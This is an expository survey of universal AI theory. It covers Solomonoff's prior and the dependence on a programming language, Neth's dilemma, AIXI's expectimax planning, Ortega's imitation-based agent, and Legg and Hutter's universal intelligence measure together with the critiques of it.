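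Sterkenburg explains why the phrase "up to a constant" can mislead. The complexities per symbol given by two fixed machines converge as the data get longer, but if we fix the data first and then choose the machines, the complexities can differ by any amount. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a similar result for priors, that at any chosen finite length, a suitable universal prior can distribute its probability over the sequences in any way. The consequences are worse for agents such as AIXI, because the choice of language affects which actions they ever try.

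One measure of simplicity does not depend on the language. In the upper bound that Troiani and Murfet prove for the log loss of $M$, only the constant changes with the language, and the term that grows with the data depends on the geometry of the statistical model. But in ordinary cases that term is only about 10 bits per parameter after a million observations, so a language constant of 1,000 bits is much larger than the difference one parameter makes.

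Two ways of avoiding the choice of language have not succeeded. One is to find a machine that is natural in some objective sense. Neth reports that Rathmanner and Hutter explored this without a conclusive result. The other is to average over all universal machines, but Young proved that any such weighted average is itself the universal prior of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a language. Young's scheme can revise the weights using earlier datasets, but it still requires a choice of initial weights.

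### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Hutter wrote in 2003 that Solomonoff's prior solves the old question of how to choose prior probabilities. Many writers also think the theory vindicates Occam's razor. They argue that preferring simplicity is a good way to predict because the universal prior gives more probability to data with short programs, and its predictions converge to the truth for every computable source.

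Sterkenburg disputes that the prior has any firm connection with short programs. The connection comes from feeding the machine fair coin flips, but almost any other computable source of random bits produces exactly the same class of universal priors. If the coin instead lands 0 nine times in ten, a program of ten zeros has probability 0.35 and a program of two ones has probability 0.01. The same prior can therefore appear to favour short programs under one definition and something else under another. Any probability distribution also corresponds to some code that gives its most likely strings the shortest codewords, so every predictor prefers simplicity in some language.

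He also denies that simplicity explains the convergence. The proof relies on dominance, which requires only that every computable source has a positive weight. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, any decreasing function of $K$ could express Occam's razor, and $2^{-K}$ is one example. If we used $4^{-K}$, the bound on the extra loss would double from $K(\mu)$ to $2K(\mu)$ bits, but the predictions would still converge. They would also converge if we gave half the total weight to a very complex hypothesis and divided the rest among the others.

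The weights determine how fast the predictor learns, and with $2^{-K}$ it learns sources with short programs soonest. A defender can cite this as a reason to prefer short programs, but it is an advantage only if the world tends to contain sources that are short in the chosen language, which is what Occam's razor was supposed to establish. Sterkenburg's criticism succeeds on this point, because the theory presupposes the preference for short programs and only works out its consequences.

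Every prior is consistent with Occam's razor in one weak sense. Its weights have a finite sum, so only finitely many programs can have a weight above any given threshold, however small. All programs beyond some length therefore fall below that threshold. But this does not determine which of two particular hypotheses gets more weight, and it holds equally for languages that treat predicates like Goodman's "grue" as basic.

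Rathmanner and Hutter's strongest claim for the theory is its breadth. They compare Solomonoff's prior to the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all their results, and so concede that induction, like deduction, needs a starting assumption. They also suggest that any useful computable method of induction approximates Solomonoff's in some way. Sterkenburg holds that every working method counts as an approximation under some choice of machine, and advises asking instead which assumptions a given method makes and on what data they hold.

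### Neth's dilemma

The prior depends on the choice of programming language and is uncomputable. Defenders have an answer to each objection, but Neth argues that the two answers are incompatible.

The choice of language stops mattering in the long run. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so neither assigns probability zero to anything that has positive probability under the other. If we rescale them to sum to one, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks to zero as the data accumulate.

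The answer to the computability problem is to use a computable approximation. Neth requires it to obey the axioms of probability, since an agent that broke them would accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss. By Putnam's argument, any such approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A different approximation can give that sequence a positive probability, so the condition for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem fails and agreement is no longer guaranteed.

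One predictor might treat every bit as a fair coin flip, while another gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to "zeros forever". If the data are all zeros, the second predictor's probability that the zeros will never stop approaches one, while the first's stays at zero. Before seeing any data, the second predictor assigns probability one half to this disagreement arising. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which says that if one prior gives positive probability to something another excludes, it also gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement on the same evidence.

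Defenders could accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences, but this would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. They could also keep the incomputable prior as their real opinion and treat approximations as tools for reporting it, though Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior. Agreeing on a natural machine would not be enough either, since there are many ways to approximate a single machine's prior.

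The argument shows that agreement is not guaranteed, but leaves open whether sensible approximations would disagree on data that anyone is likely to meet. It is directed against the claim that one prior suits everybody, so, as Neth points out, it does not affect Bayesians who regard priors as personal.

### Prediction from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and propose replacing it with *accessibility*, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Some excellent predictors are inaccessible because their code would have to contain information that isn't available yet, such as next year's sports results. A learner hasn't failed if it loses to one of these, and should only try to predict almost as well as the predictors it could have used.

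What is accessible depends on what one already has. To specify the text of *Hamlet*, one can write it all out, send a compressed file to someone with software that can open it, send a one-line download command to someone with an internet connection, or say "the text of *Hamlet*" to someone who owns a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner has available its *information vantage point*. More material is not always better, because in a library of every possible book, directions to *Hamlet* would be as long as the play.

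To make this precise, they give the universal machine a second input, an endless string $q$ that its program can consult at any time, like a snapshot of the internet. $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the machine, fed coin flips and with access to $q$, prints something that begins with $x$. A program can then find an interpreter in $q$ instead of containing it. If the interpreter is one of a billion items there, the program needs a self-delimiting address of about 60 bits, plus fixed instructions to fetch and run the interpreter, however long the interpreter is.

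Now take a rival predictor with code $p$. The theorem measures how much $p$ reveals about the data $x$ beyond what $q$ reveals:

$$I^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

This is the number of bits of log loss that the universal predictor would save on $x$ if it could also consult $p$. The theorem states that on every sequence $x$,

$$\text{loss of }M^q-\text{loss of the rival}\;\le\;I^q(p:x)+O(1),$$

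where the constant depends only on the universal machine. The proof is short. A universal predictor that can read $p$ can run the rival, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Access to $q$ as well costs it at most another constant. The rival's lead over $M^q$ is therefore at most what $M^q$ would gain from reading $p$, and this gain is $I^q(p:x)$. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from.

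The older bound let a rival lead by as much as the complexity of its code. If the code has ten million bits and only 50 of them relate to the data, the new bound reduces the maximum lead from ten million bits to about 50. The older bound set no useful limit for a rival with an endless supply of random bits, but the new one keeps that rival's lead small if those bits are unrelated to the data. A rival that has stored 10,000 unpredictable bits of the test answers can still lead by 10,000 bits.

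No program can reliably produce such a rival without already containing information about the data. A companion theorem considers any program, possibly one that flips coins, that writes the code for a predictor. On average, the code contains no more information about the data than the program itself did, and no more than the program's length plus a constant. The chance of exceeding the length limit by 20 bits is below one in a million.

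In the example with 19 inputs, this gives a reason to prefer $f(x)=x$. A learner can easily have a rule that selects this function after the first observation, but it has no accessible way to pick out the cubic, whose formula contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11, before seeing all three observations. The reason is relative, because $M^q$ may still predict badly and the theorem guarantees only that no accessible alternative would have done much better.

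This is a better answer to the problem of language than a search for one natural machine, because the contents of $q$ are a fact about the learner's situation. A learner whose library held an ordinary and a grue-like interpreter at equally short addresses would take both seriously, and would do little worse than if it had used the right one from the start. Some arbitrariness remains in the constants, though a suitable choice of machine can reportedly keep them small. Neth's dilemma also remains, because $M^q$ is as incomputable as $M$ and anyone who wants to use it must choose an approximation.

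The theorem also leaves out computing time. Suppose $q$ contains the product of two large primes, 2,000 bits long, and the data are the two primes. A short program can find them by trying every possible divisor, so a rival with the primes already stored has almost no advantage by the theorem's measure. In practice the rival's advantage would be overwhelming, because no computer could finish the search. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. They write that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered it. They leave the trade-off between computing time and the amount of data a learner needs to other work.

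## AIXI: choosing actions with the universal prior

Solomonoff's predictor does not influence the sequence it predicts. Even if it gives rain too low a probability, it still observes whether it rains. But an agent's actions affect what happens next, and the agent never observes what its other options would have led to. Hutter's agent AIXI therefore uses hypotheses whose predictions depend on its actions, and it plans using the weighted average of all of them.

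### Environments that respond

The observation $o_k$ and the reward $r_k$ together form the *percept* $e_k$. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\nu(e_1\mid a_1)\,\nu(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\cdots\nu(e_t\mid a_1e_1\ldots a_t)$$

for the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$.

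Hutter also requires each hypothesis about the environment to be a *chronological* Turing machine, which reads an action, writes a percept, and only then reads the next action. A reward therefore cannot depend on later actions.

The mixture has the same form as Solomonoff's:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. After each cycle, the agent uses the new percept to update the environments' weights by Bayes' rule. Choosing an action does not change the weights, because the environments don't assign probabilities to actions.

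### Planning against the mixture

When the agent knows its environment, there is a standard way to find the best action, which works backwards from the last cycle. Hutter's main idea was to keep this method and put $\xi$ in place of the known environment. Let $h$ be the history so far and $V^*(h)$ the highest expected reward still obtainable. Then

$$V^*(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\,\big[\,r+V^*(hae)\,\big]$$

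where $r$ is the reward in percept $e$, and $V^*$ is zero once the last cycle is over. In the last cycle, the agent compares the expected reward of each action and takes the highest. One cycle earlier, it adds to each possible reward the value of the best final action after that percept, and so on back to the present.

The calculation, called *expectimax* search, follows a tree that branches alternately on actions and percepts, taking the maximum over actions and the average over percepts. It resembles the search in a chess program, except that it averages over percepts where the chess program assumes the opponent's best reply. With two actions and four possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of paths by eight, giving about $10^{18}$ paths over 20 cycles. This growth is a separate problem from the incomputability of $\xi$.

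### The formula in one line

Hutter writes the whole agent as a single expression for the action in cycle $k$:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- $U$ is the universal machine, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each program is a candidate environment.
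- The condition under the last sum selects the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, return exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Adding up their weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ gives the weight of one complete possible life.
- The bracket contains the rewards from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Earlier rewards are the same whatever the agent does now, so the formula leaves them out.
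- Each $\sum_{o_ir_i}$ adds up the possible percepts in cycle $i$, and each $\max_{a_i}$ picks the best action there.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action for the present cycle, where a plain maximum would return its value.

Actions and percepts from before cycle $k$ take the values they actually had. Programs that would have returned different percepts drop out of the sum, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. The formula omits the division by the probability of the history in Bayes' rule because dividing every action's score by the same number doesn't change which action scores highest.

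The programs $q$ are deterministic, but the agent can still handle chance. According to *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), the sum over programs is formally equivalent to one over stochastic environments. Kim and Lee can therefore define AIXI more compactly as the optimal policy in the mixture environment:

$$\pi^*_\xi(h)=\arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a)$$

Here $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$ is the expected reward, under $\xi$, of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards.

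The one-line formula and the backwards calculation can differ if some programs stop producing output. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that $\xi$ is not a true probability measure, so AIXI is not simply the known-environment agent with $\xi$ substituted for the known environment. Suppose $m$ is 10 and a program returns percepts for five cycles and then stops. The one-line formula ignores this program completely, but the backwards calculation counts the rewards it gives before stopping. Kim and Lee avoid the issue by requiring every environment's probabilities to sum to one.

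### When a risk is worth taking

For example, an agent might have two actions and only two hypotheses, environment A with weight 0.4 and environment B with weight 0.6. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action always gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B.

With one cycle left, the agent takes the safe action, since the risky action has an expected reward of only 0.4. With three cycles left, it should take the risky action first. If the reward is 1, the agent is in A, and it repeats the risky action for a total of 3. If the reward is 0, the agent is in B, and it takes the safe action twice for a total of 1. The expected total is $0.4\times 3+0.6\times 1=1.8$, compared with 1.5 for taking the safe action every time.

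| Cycles | Safe throughout | Risky first, then the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Playing safe once and then trying the risky action would give $0.5+1.1=1.6$, so with three cycles the agent should not wait. In general, with $m$ cycles left, the risky action is worth trying if the weight of A is above $1/(m+1)$. If A had a weight of 1/1024, the agent would need at least 1,024 cycles left for the risky action to be worth trying.

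The risky action scores well because the calculation includes what the agent will do after seeing the result, not because the formula rewards curiosity. An agent that had to fix all three actions in advance could expect at most 1.5, by playing safe. An agent told its environment at the start could expect $0.4\times 3+0.6\times 1.5=2.1$. AIXI's 1.8 lies between these. Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the general rule that the best value in a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the best values in its environments.

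Many practical systems explore because their designers add a bonus for novel or unpredictable observations. Suppose the risky action were instead a lottery that paid 1 with probability 0.4, independently each time. Its expected reward on the first try would be the same 0.4, but the agent would learn nothing about later tries from the result, so AIXI would never play, while an agent with a bonus for unpredictability could keep playing forever. *From AGI to ASI* draws the same contrast and adds that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

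This kind of exploration requires a model to plan with. Kim and Lee designed a different universal agent, AIQI, which predicts the future reward of each action directly from experience, without simulating its environment. It explores by taking random actions at a fixed rate.

### What the formula leaves open

According to Hutter, AIXI's actions are completely determined once one chooses any finite sets of actions and percepts, any reasonable universal machine and any large lifetime. These choices affect what the agent does.

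**The horizon.** Suppose an agent's only reward is a prize it can collect once, worth $1-1/k$ in cycle $k$. With a fixed lifetime, it collects in its last cycle. If it lives forever and does not discount, waiting one more cycle always increases the prize, so it never collects. Hutter summarises this as "immortal agents can be lazy". An agent that always looks ten cycles ahead also never collects, because it plans to collect in the last of those ten cycles and postpones the plan again each cycle. Hutter calls such behaviour time-inconsistent.

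Discounting can solve the problem. If each cycle's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the agent collects in cycle 4, when the prize is worth 0.75. This *geometric* discount is the only one that is consistent over time and treats every cycle alike, but the agent's horizon never changes. With a factor of 0.99, half of the total weight on future rewards always falls within the next 69 cycles. Hutter also considers weighting the reward in cycle $k$ by $1/(k(k+1))$. After 1,000 cycles, half of the remaining weight then falls on the next 1,000, so the horizon grows with the agent's age. The most far-sighted choice is $2^{-K(k)}$, which makes the horizon grow faster than any computable function.

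AIXI's formula requires every percept to include a numerical reward but does not define how that reward is produced. Hutter put the reward on the environment's side because people will eventually be part of that environment, and they want to dictate what is good. He suggests that a robot's reward might combine its battery level and the condition of its body with signals from a teacher. Someone has to choose how to combine these, and that choice changes the resulting agent.

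The sets of actions and percepts must both be finite for the maxima and sums to be well defined. How designers divide a task into actions can greatly change its difficulty. Hutter's lecture slides describe environments in which one action is correct and all others earn nothing. With $2^{20}$ actions, about 20 bits specify the correct one, and a predictor would make only about 20 mistakes on a sequence with a description that short. But the agent learns from each failure only that one action was wrong, so it may need about a million attempts. If it could enter the 20 bits one at a time and see after each whether it was correct, it would make at most 20 mistakes.

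**The universal machine.** In the two-environment example, the weights of A and B were in the ratio 2 to 3. In a language where A's program is ten bits longer and B's is unchanged, the ratio becomes 2 to 3,072, and the risky action is worth trying only if the agent's lifetime is at least 1,537 cycles. With a shorter lifetime, the agent always takes the safe action. Both environments pay 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never receives evidence that could correct its weights. A predictor with a poor choice of language, by contrast, keeps getting data. This example suggests that the choice of machine can matter just as much as the horizon, although Hutter, in his slides, calls the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI.

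### A universal agent without a reward

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes a universal agent whose hypotheses are programs that generate whole histories, including the agent's actions. Each hypothesis therefore predicts the agent's next action as well as the world's next observation. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and takes the action that hypothesis predicts, without planning or maximising reward.

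Because these hypotheses assign probabilities to actions, ordinary conditioning would go wrong. Suppose two programs have equal weight and make the same predictions about how the world responds. One assigns probability 0.9 to the agent pressing a button, and the other assigns 0.1. If the agent presses it, ordinary conditioning raises the first program's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the agent press the button again with probability 0.82. The agent has begun to form a habit by treating its own random choice as evidence, even though it has learned nothing about the world.

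Ortega prevents this by treating the agent's actions as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causation for a variable that someone sets from outside. An intervention carries no information about what would normally have caused it. The weight of program $p$ after $t$ cycles is then

$$w_p(h_t)\;\propto\;w_p\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k\mid a_1o_1\ldots a_{k-1}o_{k-1}a_k)$$

The product contains only the probabilities of observations. AIXI needs no such correction, because its environments never assign probabilities to actions.

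The agent still has to learn from examples which actions are appropriate. It observes other people's actions, so these count as evidence. Suppose it sees a series of questions with answers, and then a question with the answer missing. Its target is the answer the environment would have supplied.

This causes a problem if the agent can tell in advance whether the world will supply an answer or the agent must provide it. Some programs predict every answer the world supplies but behave quite differently when the agent has to respond, and no observation can rule them out. Ortega therefore adds a *gate*, which flips a coin at each gap to decide whether the world or the agent fills it. The coin's bias may depend on the history but not on the missing answer, and the agent does not see the result before committing to its answer.

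Under these conditions, Ortega proves a bound much like Solomonoff's. The gaps that the world fills are a random sample of all the gaps, so accuracy there carries over to the gaps that the agent fills. If the target answers are deterministic and $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the program that describes the world, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of wrong answers}]\;\le\;r\,\ln(1/w_\mu)$$

where $r$ is the largest odds that the gate gives to the agent having to answer. For a 100-bit program and a fair coin, the agent makes at most about 69 mistakes on average, over all time. If the agent has to answer nine times in ten, $r$ is 9 and the bound rises to about 624, because the world supplies fewer examples for each answer it demands.

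Ortega also shows that a suitable series of examples can teach the agent any computable rule, which can include reward maximisation. For instance, each question could describe a small decision problem with its rewards and horizon, and each answer could give the best plan. The horizon is then part of the question rather than a fixed setting of the agent.

### What each agent needs

| | AIXI | Ortega's agent |
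|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Environments that respond to actions | Generators of whole histories |
| Evidence | Percepts | Observations |
| Choice of action | Highest expected reward | Sampled from the predicted next action |
| Reward | In every percept | Optional, as one kind of observation |
| Horizon or discount | Required | No separate setting |
| Examples of good behaviour | Optional | Required for the guarantee |
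| Rule for whose turn it is | Fixed alternation | A gate that the agent cannot anticipate |
| Universal machine or prior weights | Required | Required |

Ortega's agent needs no reward signal, but it does need regular examples of what to do. The theorem measures agreement with the answers the world would have given, so an agent that learns from careless examples will act carelessly. Ortega states that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent can detect when the examples are about to stop, or if the gate tends to hide a particular kind of answer. Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable.

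The two-environment example shows what planning contributes. Ortega notes that earlier methods of this kind typically paired each environment with its best policy. An agent that samples from such pairs would take the risky action with probability 0.4 in every cycle until it had tried that action once, however many cycles were left. Its expected total is about 1.63 over three cycles, compared with AIXI's 1.8, and 0.46 over a single cycle, compared with 0.5. Ortega's own agent has no such pairing built in, so its choice depends on the examples it has observed. If everyone it observed in that situation played safe, it will most likely play safe too, even with a thousand cycles left.

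## The universal intelligence measure

The two-environment example ranked agents by expected total reward, averaged over the environments they might be in. Legg and Hutter proposed defining any agent's intelligence as the same average taken over every computable environment.

### From a sentence to a formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from psychologists' definitions of intelligence, such as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Most of these describe an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings it does not fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out reasoning, planning and memory because these are means of achieving goals, and a machine might have other means that humans lack.

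An agent must be able to find out what its goal is. Trainers cannot explain a trick to a dog in words, so they reward the behaviour they want, and Legg and Hutter do the same with agents. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, guessing one is right 32 per cent of the time and guessing two is right 64 per cent of the time. A player who notices the bias and switches from one to two therefore doubles its average winnings.

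In the universal intelligence measure, the "wide range of environments" is every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. A larger set would include environments with no finite description. No computer could run a test in these, and most would have no structure for an agent to learn.

Measuring how well an agent "achieves goals" requires a rule for comparing early and late rewards. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36. They are level after 640 cycles, and after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. A fixed discount factor would determine which agent scores higher, but someone would have to choose it, and whatever effective horizon it sets, there is a task that needs a longer one.

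Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards never total more than 1. Such an environment might pay at most 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then simply

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+r_3+\cdots\,]\;\le\;1$$

Each environment sets its own timetable, so the measure needs no discount. The limit also keeps the score finite.

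The last step is to combine infinitely many values into one number. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, so some environments must count more than others. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, which intelligence tests already apply. On such a test, the only correct answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The measure should therefore favour agents that expect simple patterns.

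Expecting simple patterns helps only on average. In another example, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whoever answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player answers yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who answers yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer no and survive. The definition averages performance over environments, so one lucky escape counts for very little.

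It might seem more natural to weight environments by difficulty than by complexity. But an environment can be extremely complicated and still pay the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it easy. Occam's razor concerns the complexity of a hypothesis about the world, not the complexity of a good strategy, so Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The score of policy $\pi$ is

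$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\Upsilon$ is the Greek letter upsilon. The weights total at most 1 and so do the rewards in each environment, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

### Scoring two agents

Suppose there are only three environments, each with a left and a right button. Environment A rewards pressing left, B rewards switching buttons at every press, and C rewards following a longer pattern in which left is correct half the time. Their illustrative complexities are 3, 4 and 7 bits. The specialist always presses left. The learner loses some reward in each environment while it works out the rule.

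| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Specialist's points | Learner's value | Learner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 bits) | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 |
| B (4 bits) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0563 |
| C (7 bits) | 0.0078 | 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.8 | 0.0063 |
| Score | | | 0.129 | | 0.175 |

The specialist is better in A, but the learner gains far more in B than it loses in A. The weights add up to 0.195, so no agent can score higher than that.

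The ranking depends on the programming language. In a language where B takes 8 bits, the specialist wins by 0.129 to 0.122. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the universal machine can change how agents compare, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and reasonably simple machines.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents informally. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a high value in the chess environment and a low value almost everywhere else. Deep Blue and an agent that acts at random both rank below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has given the most reward after each observation. Unlike the basic learner, an agent that remembers two steps can also exploit environments like B.

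An agent can also earn more reward by planning further ahead. In their playground example, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest in cycle $k$ for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb for no reward and then slide down in cycle $k+1$ for a reward of $2^{-(k+1)}$. An agent that considers only its next reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total. One that plans two steps ahead can alternate between climbing and sliding and collect 1/3.

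### What follows from the formula

AIXI has the highest score by construction. A policy's value in a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, so $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in the universal mixture. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this value. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that the measure is right. The justification for the measure depends on the steps from the informal definition of intelligence to the formula.

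The scale is continuous, with no threshold at which an agent becomes intelligent. It is also not defined relative to people. An IQ score places someone within a population whose average is set to 100. A relative score like this would work badly for machines, because some may outperform others by orders of magnitude and the population changes with every new model. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would fall on their scale. Because much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses, they suggest that a person might not score highly compared with some learning algorithms.

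No program can compute the score, because it depends on $K$. Legg and Hutter compare the measure to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but defining randomness by a fixed set of tests would be worse, since someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to state the ideal and then look for better ways to test for it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to develop such a test, describes the original measure as a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly.

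### The weight of simple environments

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) includes the objection that the formula gives very high weight to the simplest problems. In the toy example, A alone has 64 per cent of the total weight. An agent that fails completely in one 20-bit environment loses less than a millionth of a point. If a program for chess and its rewards took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, to the agent's score.

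Legg and Hutter hold that an agent with a very high score must still do reasonably well in many complex environments. Counting the environments gives this claim some support. There are up to $2^n$ programs of $n$ bits, so the number of environments grows almost as fast as their individual weights shrink. Environments with a complexity of about 1,000 bits have a combined weight of $2^{-K(1000)}$, up to a constant factor. If specifying the number 1,000 takes 16 bits, that is about one part in 65,000.

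A general ability to learn complicated rules therefore makes a small but real difference to the score, while mastery of any one complicated subject makes practically none. This is the right result for Deep Blue if we want to measure generality. But medicine and law are also single complicated subjects, and an agent could be useless at both and still score extremely close to the maximum.

### One world among all the computable ones

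People want machines that work in the world they live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here than universal AI. A self-driving system, for example, would be safer on the road than an AIXI that had never seen one, although it would do worse than AIXI in most other environments.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) goes further and rejects the single absolute scale. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so we can speak of general fitness, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. The mind is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page, probably because they evolved to navigate. They are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes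 to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and that the only range we can meaningfully assess at present is tasks relevant to humans.

Defenders can reply that our world is very probably among the computable environments in the sum. Legg and Hutter note that no known physical law is incomputable, and that even if one were, a computable approximation would be accurate in a huge range of situations. *From AGI to ASI* adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained model gives AIXI the same training data. A specialised model may still win on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI is certain to overtake it as the set widens towards all computable tasks.

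Including our world in the sum is a weak defence, because it is only one term and its weight may be tiny. A stronger reply is to change the weights. *From AGI to ASI* considers limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, and a softer one would just give such tasks more weight, for example by choosing a universal machine on which they have short programs. This answers the objection, but it also means accepting Chollet's point that someone has to choose the range of tasks.

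### Reward, punishment and indifference

The formula measures all success as reward and leaves out consciousness, creativity and understanding. Legg and Hutter answer that if any of these affects how well an agent performs in some well-defined environment, the score already includes the effect. If it makes no measurable difference, they argue, it does not matter for building powerful machines. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes as intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter would accept a high score for such a machine if it performed well across a huge range of environments.

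An agent can score badly because it is unable to earn reward or because it is not trying to. Legg and Hutter reply that the intelligence of an agent that pursues no goal would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Their reply does not address an agent that skilfully pursues a goal of its own and ignores the reward signal. Since no reward is negative in the original measure, that agent's score would depend on how many environments happen to reward what it does anyway.

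Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, removed this luck by letting rewards range from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image, which reverses the sign of each reward. Every agent has a *dual*, which behaves as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. They proved that a dual agent in a mirrored environment earns the negative of what the original agent earns in the original environment.

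For example, suppose an environment allows ten button presses and gives a reward of 0.1 for each press of the left button and −0.1 for each press of the right. Its mirror image swaps the two rewards. One agent always presses left. A second agent presses left first, then stays with left if the reward is positive and otherwise switches to right.

| Agent | Original | Mirror image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
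| Always left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Follows reward | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Dual of "follows reward" | −0.8 | −1 | −1.8 |

The sums balance in this way only if both environments have the same weight. In an ordinary programming language, one of the two may need a longer program. Alexander and Hutter therefore require every program to begin with one of two keywords, one of which tells the machine to reverse the rewards. An environment and its mirror image then always have programs of equal length, and for every agent

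$$\Upsilon(\text{dual of }\pi)=-\Upsilon(\pi)$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it must score 0. An agent that acts at random and one that always presses the same button therefore both score 0, which gives the scale a natural zero point.

Agents that reliably collect punishments now have negative scores. Alexander and Hutter compare them to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. The absolute value of the score measures how far an agent can push its reward in either direction, and they consider this measure equally valid. Someone who knew that an agent's score was negative could reverse its rewards and put it to use. But Alexander and Hutter also construct a symmetric machine for which no program can determine the sign of every agent's score.

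Allowing punishment also creates a technical problem. If an environment gives rewards of +1 and −1 in turn, the running total of rewards never converges, so the sum over environments must exclude such cases. The change also only partly solves the original problem. A brilliant agent with a goal of its own no longer gains or loses by accident, but it still gets the same score as a random agent.

### The cost of computing

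The agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits for the agent to move, so an agent that needed a billion years for each move would score the same as one that made the same moves immediately. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) observe in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that work on universal AI did not consider learning with limited capacity. A real agent cannot store everything it might need, so how well it learns depends partly on what it keeps and discards.

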